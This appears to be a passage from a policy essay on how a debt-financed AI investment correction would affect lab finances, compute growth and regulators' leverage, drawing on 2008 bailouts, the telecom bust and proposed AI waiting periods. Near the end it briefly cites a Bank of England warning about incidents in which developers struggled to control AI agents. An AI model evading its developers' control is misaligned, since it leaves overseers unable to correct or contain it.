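A fall in share prices doesn't shut down existing chips, but it can leave a lab unable to pay for them. Labs differ greatly in how much they rely on investors to cover this expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about $40 billion a year, less than its annualised revenue in May. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and its annualised revenue had passed $25 billion in February. Unless OpenAI's revenue has since doubled, investors have to pay for part of its computing, so a long slump in share prices would force it to cut back sooner than Anthropic.

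Anthropic's position could also worsen quickly, because it has promised to buy far more compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports from the company's amended share-sale filing that $70.7 billion of these obligations falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and that $451.6 billion will arise before the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching promise and can leave at any time. The $81 billion from the November share sale gives the company time, but it can cover bills of that size only if its sales grow.

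Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the danger on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, before most of these commitments. A lab has to reserve data centres one or two years before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, a pace that would take it from about $10 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he bought computing power on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". The same would happen if the growth came a year late.

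Amodei had a reason to stress the danger, because he was explaining why Anthropic spent less than some rivals, whom he accused of not understanding their risks. But his arithmetic is sound. He was more confident about the technology than about how fast businesses would adopt it, and thought that trillions of dollars of revenue might arrive anywhere from immediately to, at the extreme, five years after powerful AI. A lab that was right about the technology could therefore still go bankrupt before the revenue arrived.

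In the short run, weak demand can speed up research. Amodei gave a simplified example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing. Half of it serves customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half goes to research, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand turns out 40% lower than expected, customers need only $30 billion of computing and pay $90 billion. The lab then has $70 billion of computing left for research, 40% more than planned, but it loses $10 billion.

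A lab with savings could use that year to train a better model. The gain might be small, since Amodei says returns diminish and 40% more computing power brings only a modest improvement. A lab that needed new investors to cover the loss would have to break its contracts or cut its research. The same disappointment could therefore widen the gap between labs.

If the weaker lab failed, its chips would still exist and a competitor could rent them. The world would lose the lab's half-finished projects and some variety in AI research, but little computing power. Total computing power would be at greater risk if the lab's suppliers then defaulted on their own loans, which would turn a problem with share financing into a problem with credit.

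### How soon the slowdown would come

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. The writer Benjamin Todd concludes that past investment has "baked in" a lot of growth, and that a cut in spending might take a couple of years to have an effect. By then AI may have advanced enough to attract new money.

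Todd also thinks share prices could crash without investment falling much, because hyperscalers' revenues depend little on the economic cycle. He adds that this seems less plausible now than when he first wrote about it, because debt pays for more of the buildout.

The two-year lag is too long for chips, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus and are installed last. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later only weeks. A hyperscaler that wanted to save money quickly could finish its buildings and leave them half empty, so computing power would fall short of plan within months. Purchase contracts would prevent some of these cuts, since the largest technology companies have signed nearly $2 trillion of them.

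Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years to complete, compared with about two for a major upgrade to an existing one. If a correction in 2027 led chipmakers to cancel new factories, the resulting chip shortage would appear in the early 2030s, possibly during a recovery.

The same 2025 study forecast that spending would slow even without a crash. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the first returns, and investors prefer to see those returns before they commit ten times more. By this reasoning, a lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2035 instead of 2030. Some of the delay that people might blame on a correction would therefore have happened anyway.

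### What could keep progress going

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have had the same effect as increasing computing power about 3.5-fold each year. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if spending stops growing, because companies can train new models on a fixed stock of chips. But those gains came while computing power for experiments was growing quickly. In the four-step model above, algorithmic progress would slow if that growth slowed.

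Research labour could offset some of that slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues also model a case in which researchers as well as experiments drive algorithmic progress. Suppose three-quarters of progress comes from computing power and a quarter from research labour. If spending halves, computing power grows at about 40% of its previous rate. If labour keeps growing as before, progress continues at 55% of the old pace (0.75 × 40% + 25%). If a bust also drove people out of the field, the pace would fall back towards 40%.

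AI systems now supply some of this labour. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. A lab that had to lay off staff could use agents to replace some of their work, but the agents would compete with experiments and paying customers for a limited supply of chips.

Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms so fast that computing power no longer limits its progress. If that happened before or during a correction, progress would no longer depend on spending in the same way, and the delays calculated above would be much too long. The singularity would also give investors a strong reason to return.

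Governments could replace some private money, and Epoch AI mentions a state-led "AI Manhattan Project" as one way to shorten construction times. But replacing half of hyperscalers' 2026 spending would cost about $390 billion a year, roughly two-fifths of US defence spending.

Chinese developers depend much less on American lenders than American developers do. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a bust would speed China's rise. Its argument rested partly on the claim that language models had reached a plateau, which their progress in 2026 has disproved. But a shortage of American money could still help Chinese competitors. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier.

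Chinese labs could close that gap during an American slowdown, but they would struggle to keep the whole field moving at its old speed. American export controls restrict their access to the most advanced chips, and more Chinese lending would not quickly change that.

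## Would a debt-financed correction strengthen or weaken regulators?

A correction would probably give financial supervisors more authority but make it harder for governments to slow AI development by law. Governments can demand a lot from companies that need public money, but the AI companies most likely to need it are neoclouds and data center developers, which have no say in how labs train and test their models. Debt also makes a mandated delay more expensive and gives lenders and savers a reason to oppose one.

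### What governments got for their money in 2008 and 2009

On 13 October 2008 the US Treasury told the heads of nine large banks to accept $125 billion of public money in exchange for preferred shares. The banks had to limit executive pay and ask permission to raise their dividends, but they did not have to lend more. Congress tightened the pay limits in February 2009, but the same law made it easier for banks to repay early. Ten large banks got permission to return $68 billion in June, and Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo repaid in December, so most of the conditions lasted little more than a year.

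Bank supervisors gained a more lasting tool in the spring of 2009, when they tested 19 banks against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required such tests regularly. Supervisors could run the 2009 tests because they already had legal powers over banks. AI regulators have few such powers. In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei was still asking the government to make safety testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

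The government imposed tougher terms on carmakers. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected the recovery plans of General Motors and Chrysler and made GM's chief executive resign, then put both companies through bankruptcy. GM closed brands such as Pontiac and Saturn, and the Treasury took about 61% of the new company. Fiat, which took over Chrysler's management, could earn a bigger stake by building a car in the United States that did 40 miles to the gallon. Four big banks, all of which had taken public money, held most of Chrysler's secured debt. They accepted about 29 cents on the dollar, although some smaller lenders objected.

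In May 2009 GM and Chrysler also backed stricter national fuel-economy rules. The rescue may not explain this, because Ford and Toyota, which had not needed a rescue, backed the rules too. In 2019 GM and Chrysler's new parent company supported the Trump administration in court against California's right to set its own limits, and in 2020 the government weakened the national standards. The companies' support for regulation faded once they no longer needed the money, although the closed brands never came back.

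A government that rescued a neocloud could ask it to report which customers were running very large training jobs. The government would have much less influence over Alphabet, which has its own profits, or over Anthropic while it can still sell shares. The lenders would be harder to pressure than Chrysler's were, because most private credit funds and pension plans don't depend on public money.

### The dispute over a federal backstop

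The argument over public money for AI began almost a year before the credit squeeze. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance AI chips. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout of AI".

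In a January letter, Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pointed out to Altman that he had declined help for OpenAI but not for the industry. Nine days before Friar's remark, OpenAI had asked the White House to offer loans and loan guarantees to manufacturers, including makers of the grid equipment that data centres need. It had also asked the government to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. If that credit applied to the computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, it would cover about $2 billion of the equipment's $5.6 billion cost.

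The form of help affects how much a government can ask in return. Any company that meets the rules can claim a tax credit, so officials have nothing to negotiate. With a loan or guarantee, the government can write conditions into the contract. The Trump administration went further with Intel in 2025, when it converted grants promised to the chipmaker into a stake of about 10%. But it agreed not to take a board seat, so the stake brought little control.

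Several American campaigners want to rule out a bailout of the AI industry now. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, two of the group's staff, argue that refusing would also win Democrats a lasting majority. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare in advance to resist demands for a bailout.

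If lenders believed a government's promise not to bail out AI companies, they would charge those companies more today, and there would be less debt that could default. But a government that keeps the promise gives up the chance to attach conditions to a rescue, and one that breaks it in a panic may have to negotiate them in a hurry. In September 2008 American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later lent the insurer AIG $85 billion.

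Some critics think a rescue has already begun in other forms. *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as full of giveaways to AI companies. "Bailout" is too strong a word for a permitting bill, because easier permits don't repay anybody's lenders. But the critics have a point about bargaining, since a government that grants favours while companies are healthy has fewer left to trade once those companies are in trouble.

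### Public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a large part of the AI industry whether or not it needs help. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*). The shares would go into a fund overseen by an independent commission. Sanders estimates that the fund would hold nearly $7 trillion, which would go toward cash payments to Americans, health care, education and housing.

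Some form of public ownership of AI companies has support well beyond the left. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to hold shares in AI companies, though not 50%. President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public".

Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, objects that seizing half of a company's stock violates the US Constitution's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property without fair payment. Sanders's bill calls the measure a tax, so a court would first have to decide whether it is one. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, worries that a government with such a stake would have an incentive never to let the companies fail.

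Kimball's worry applies most strongly in a correction. If AI shares fell by half, the fund would lose about $3.5 trillion and the payments households had come to expect would shrink. Voters would then have the same interest in high AI share prices as any other shareholder, and a regulator who wanted to delay a new model would be cutting their income. The bill would also not help a company short of cash, because it would transfer existing shares without providing new money, and those shares would rank behind every lender. The Treasury got its stake in GM by supplying money after the company had failed, when a court could clear away most of the old debt.

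### What a 60-to-90-day wait would cost

In November 2026, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but outlined a law to slow it. One of his five proposals is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help to improve later ones. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

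The worst case for lenders would be a rule that stopped a site's income. A site with $1.12 of cash for each $1 due can lose about 10.7% of a year's cash, or 39 days' worth, before it falls short. The table compares it with the two invented chip loans from the earlier example, where a subsidiary earns $3.5 billion a year and spends $1 billion on running costs. In the first row, the tenant pays the running costs. With the chip loans, the subsidiary's costs continue when the rent stops, so those loans lose more for each idle day.

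| Borrower | Days without rent before cash falls short | Cash per $1 due after 60 days without rent | Cash per $1 due after 90 days without rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site with $1.12 per $1 due | 39 | $0.94 | $0.84 |
| Four-year chip loan | About 9 | $0.80 | $0.68 |
| Six-year chip loan | About 80 | $1.11 | $0.95 |

A site on Hyperion's scale, with payments of roughly $2.5 billion a year, would be about $160 million short after 60 days and $390 million after 90. Its owners could cover the shortfall once, but might not if the agency kept extending the wait.

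Amodei's proposal is much milder than this. Labs could still sell the new model to customers and do research with older ones. Most tenants, including Meta at Hyperion, would owe rent whatever they did with the computing, and labs would still owe their take-or-pay bills. Lenders would therefore be paid on time, and the labs' shareholders would bear the cost of any computing the labs couldn't use well.

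The cost of waiting is large but probably bearable for a lab with savings. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for computing in the 12 months after September 2026. If half of that is for research and every research chip stood idle, a 60-day wait would waste $5.8 billion and a 90-day wait $8.7 billion. In practice, most of the chips would be used for other work. Anthropic could cover the cost with money from its share sale. A lab that needs investors to pay part of its computing bill would find the wait harder to afford, and a default would hurt its suppliers and their lenders.

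Delayed income matters more than idle chips. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If a lab's sales triple every year and the wait delays all of that growth by two months, its sales on any given date would be about 17% lower than planned, while its rent and interest would stay the same. A shareholder who wants a 10% yearly return would lose only about 1.6% of the value of the lab's profits if they arrived two months late, provided no rival took the customers in the meantime. The same delay can therefore cause a patient owner only a small loss but make a company with tight payments default.

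Companies that are still building would also suffer, because many will have to refinance their construction loans. Lenders could plan for a fixed 90-day wait more easily than for one an agency could extend at its discretion, so they would probably charge more for the second kind. Some tenants might also claim that a new rule excused them from their leases, as Oracle tried to do over delays in New Mexico. That claim would be weak under Amodei's rule, which doesn't stop anybody from using a building, and leases often require rent even when they excuse other obligations.

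Companies can have reasons other than debt to resist delay. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors. Anthropic gets most of its outside money from shareholders, so shareholders can evidently want speed too. Its shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, but one morning's price is weak evidence of what shareholders thought of it.

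Anthropic has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's model suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue, and that a 14-day wait on every new model would delay them longer.

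### Who would side with the borrowers

If a rule threatened payments to lenders, many people outside the AI industry would have reason to oppose it. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), the public pension plans of New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund for digital infrastructure, and large American life insurers have nearly $1 trillion in private credit of all kinds. The paper adds that President Trump told federal agencies in August 2025 to make it easier for ordinary retirement accounts to hold such investments. An official who delayed a new model could therefore face complaints from teachers' and firefighters' pension trustees as well as from AI companies.

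But savers don't always side with borrowers. In January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle, alleging that the documents for its $18 billion bond sale had misled buyers. Pension savers want borrowers to be honest and to repay, so they would probably welcome stricter disclosure and oppose a rule that cut borrowers' income.

Governments may also fear being blamed for a crash. American growth has depended heavily on AI investment, so an official who ordered a delay shortly before spending fell would struggle to prove that it would have fallen anyway. Financing the investment with equity would not remove that fear, because a collapse in AI shares would also hurt households. Debt makes the fear more specific, since a company can name the date a loan is due and the number of jobs that depend on it.

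### Telecoms after 2001

American telecoms companies used their slump to argue for lighter rules. Since 1996 the law had required the former local telephone monopolies, known as the Bells, to rent parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The Bells said they would not lay fibre to people's homes if they had to share it. In February 2002 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have removed much of this requirement, but the Senate did not pass it.

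The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, then gave the Bells part of what they wanted. In February 2003 it exempted most new fibre to homes from the sharing rules, while keeping many of the rules for the older network. A court struck down some of the remaining rules in 2004, and the commission phased them out.

The telecom bust supports the claim that a slump in investment weakens regulators, but it is poor evidence that debt does. The Bells, the strongest carriers in the industry, could offer regulators new investment. WorldCom and many small competitors depended on the rules requiring the Bells to share their networks, but they had heavy debts or were already bankrupt, had little to offer, and lost the argument. In an AI correction, hyperscalers would be in the Bells' position and could offer to restart construction in return for weaker safety rules.

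The same bust led to stricter rules in another field, corporate accounting. WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that its accounts were false, and five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made executives certify their companies' accounts and created a new regulator for auditors. Congress had passed no comparable law in the two years since technology shares peaked, but it acted after fraud at Enron and WorldCom gave it particular people to blame.

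### Laws passed after crashes

The legal historian Stuart Banner found that most of the major new securities rules in 300 years of English and American law followed a crash. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934 after the crash of 1929, and passed Dodd-Frank in 2010 after the banking crisis.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, explained in 2012 why rules passed after a crash often weaken later. Ordinary investors are numerous and badly organised, so they normally have little influence. A crash makes them angry enough for politicians to act on their behalf. As markets recover, the public loses interest, but the industry keeps lobbying over the details of the rules, exemptions and regulators' budgets. Coffee compares the strictness of regulation to a sine curve that rises after a crash and falls during the recovery.

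Dodd-Frank has followed this pattern. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the strictest supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker supervision in its review. The laws of the 1930s lasted longer. That also fits Coffee's account, because American shares didn't regain their 1929 peak until 1954. But these few laws aren't enough to tell how much the length of the slump mattered.

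If Coffee is right, a debt-financed correction would give reformers more time than a fall in share prices alone. Telecoms defaults peaked more than two years after technology shares did, and Hepp expects AI defaults to emerge slowly too. AI shares, by contrast, recovered part of their November losses within weeks.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, doubts that laws written in a panic are good. In 2005 she reviewed the research behind several of Sarbanes-Oxley's governance rules and found little evidence that they would help. She argues that Congress adopted ideas already in circulation without examining them properly. Coffee replies that if reformers wait for a calmer time, they will usually get no law at all.

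Romano's point suggests that the details of new AI rules would depend on which proposals were ready. After a wave of defaults, Congress would probably look first at proposals on disclosure and lending, because those address what went wrong. A crash would give it no obvious reason to require tests of whether models could help make biological weapons, or a waiting period before AI is used to improve its successors. It might make such measures seem less urgent, because many people would conclude that AI had been overrated, although the models would be as capable as before.

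### What financial supervisors can do

Central banks, insurance and securities supervisors, and accounting standard-setters have no general authority over AI models, but they can influence how cheaply AI companies borrow.

| Authority | What it can change | Likely effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks and other bank supervisors | The capital that banks need for loans to developers and private credit funds | Banks lend less or charge more |
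| Insurance supervisors | The capital that insurers need for data-centre bonds | Long-term borrowing costs more |
| Securities supervisors | What borrowers and funds must disclose | Investors can judge the risks better |
| Accounting standard-setters | Which vehicles and leases count as a company's debt | Companies look more indebted |

In January 2026, four Democratic senators, including Warren, asked regulators to use some of these powers. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that losses on AI debt could spread to "businesses and households completely disconnected from the AI sector". They wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that Bessent chairs, to open a formal investigation by 13 February. They also wanted the Office of Financial Research to force banks, insurers and private credit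 funds to hand over data. Dodd-Frank created both bodies. The senators predicted that neoclouds would be the first companies to get into trouble, as happened in the October squeeze.

Even someone who thinks the senators are too gloomy has good reason to support collecting the data. A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago study cited by Quinn Emanuel found that banks' loans to AI-related industries averaged just 0.8% of their assets, but according to the study, banks probably had further exposure through their loans to private credit funds.

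In June, Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require the data collection (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act*, 2026). The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would also make the office recommend ways to reduce the risk. The bill went to the Banking Committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Its sponsors may have a better chance of passing it in the next Congress, since the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

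Supervisors who restrict one kind of lender may move the business to another. In 2013 three American bank regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from lending to heavily indebted companies. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that large banks cut back and non-bank lenders took over much of the business, partly with money they borrowed from banks. Two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025.

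Accounting rules have a similar history. After Enron hid debts in separate vehicles, standard-setters decided in 2003 that a company must generally include a vehicle's debts if it would bear most of the expected losses. Companies learned to arrange deals around that calculation, so after the 2008 crisis the standard-setters switched to asking who controls the vehicle's most important decisions. The newer test let Meta leave Beignet's bonds off its books. Meta would have found this harder under the older test, because its guarantee covers most of a likely loss.

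Cyberattacks and operational failures give financial supervisors another reason to take an interest in AI. The Bank of England warned in November that more capable AI agents were making both more prominent threats to financial stability, and it cited recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control the agents. These risks give a central bank grounds to question how banks use AI, but not the power to decide when a lab may train a new model. A supervisor who raised the cost of data-centre loans to control training could expect a challenge in court.

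Credit rules would also be a blunt way to make AI safer, because they would make building more expensive for careful and careless labs alike. They would affect neoclouds and developers most, and have little effect on a hyperscaler that pays from its profits.

Supervisors are also likely to loosen credit rules in a correction, because stricter ones could turn a shortage of loans into widespread bankruptcies. In the early 1980s, when many American savings and loan associations were insolvent, regulators lowered the associations' capital requirements and let them keep lending. Taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion for the failures.
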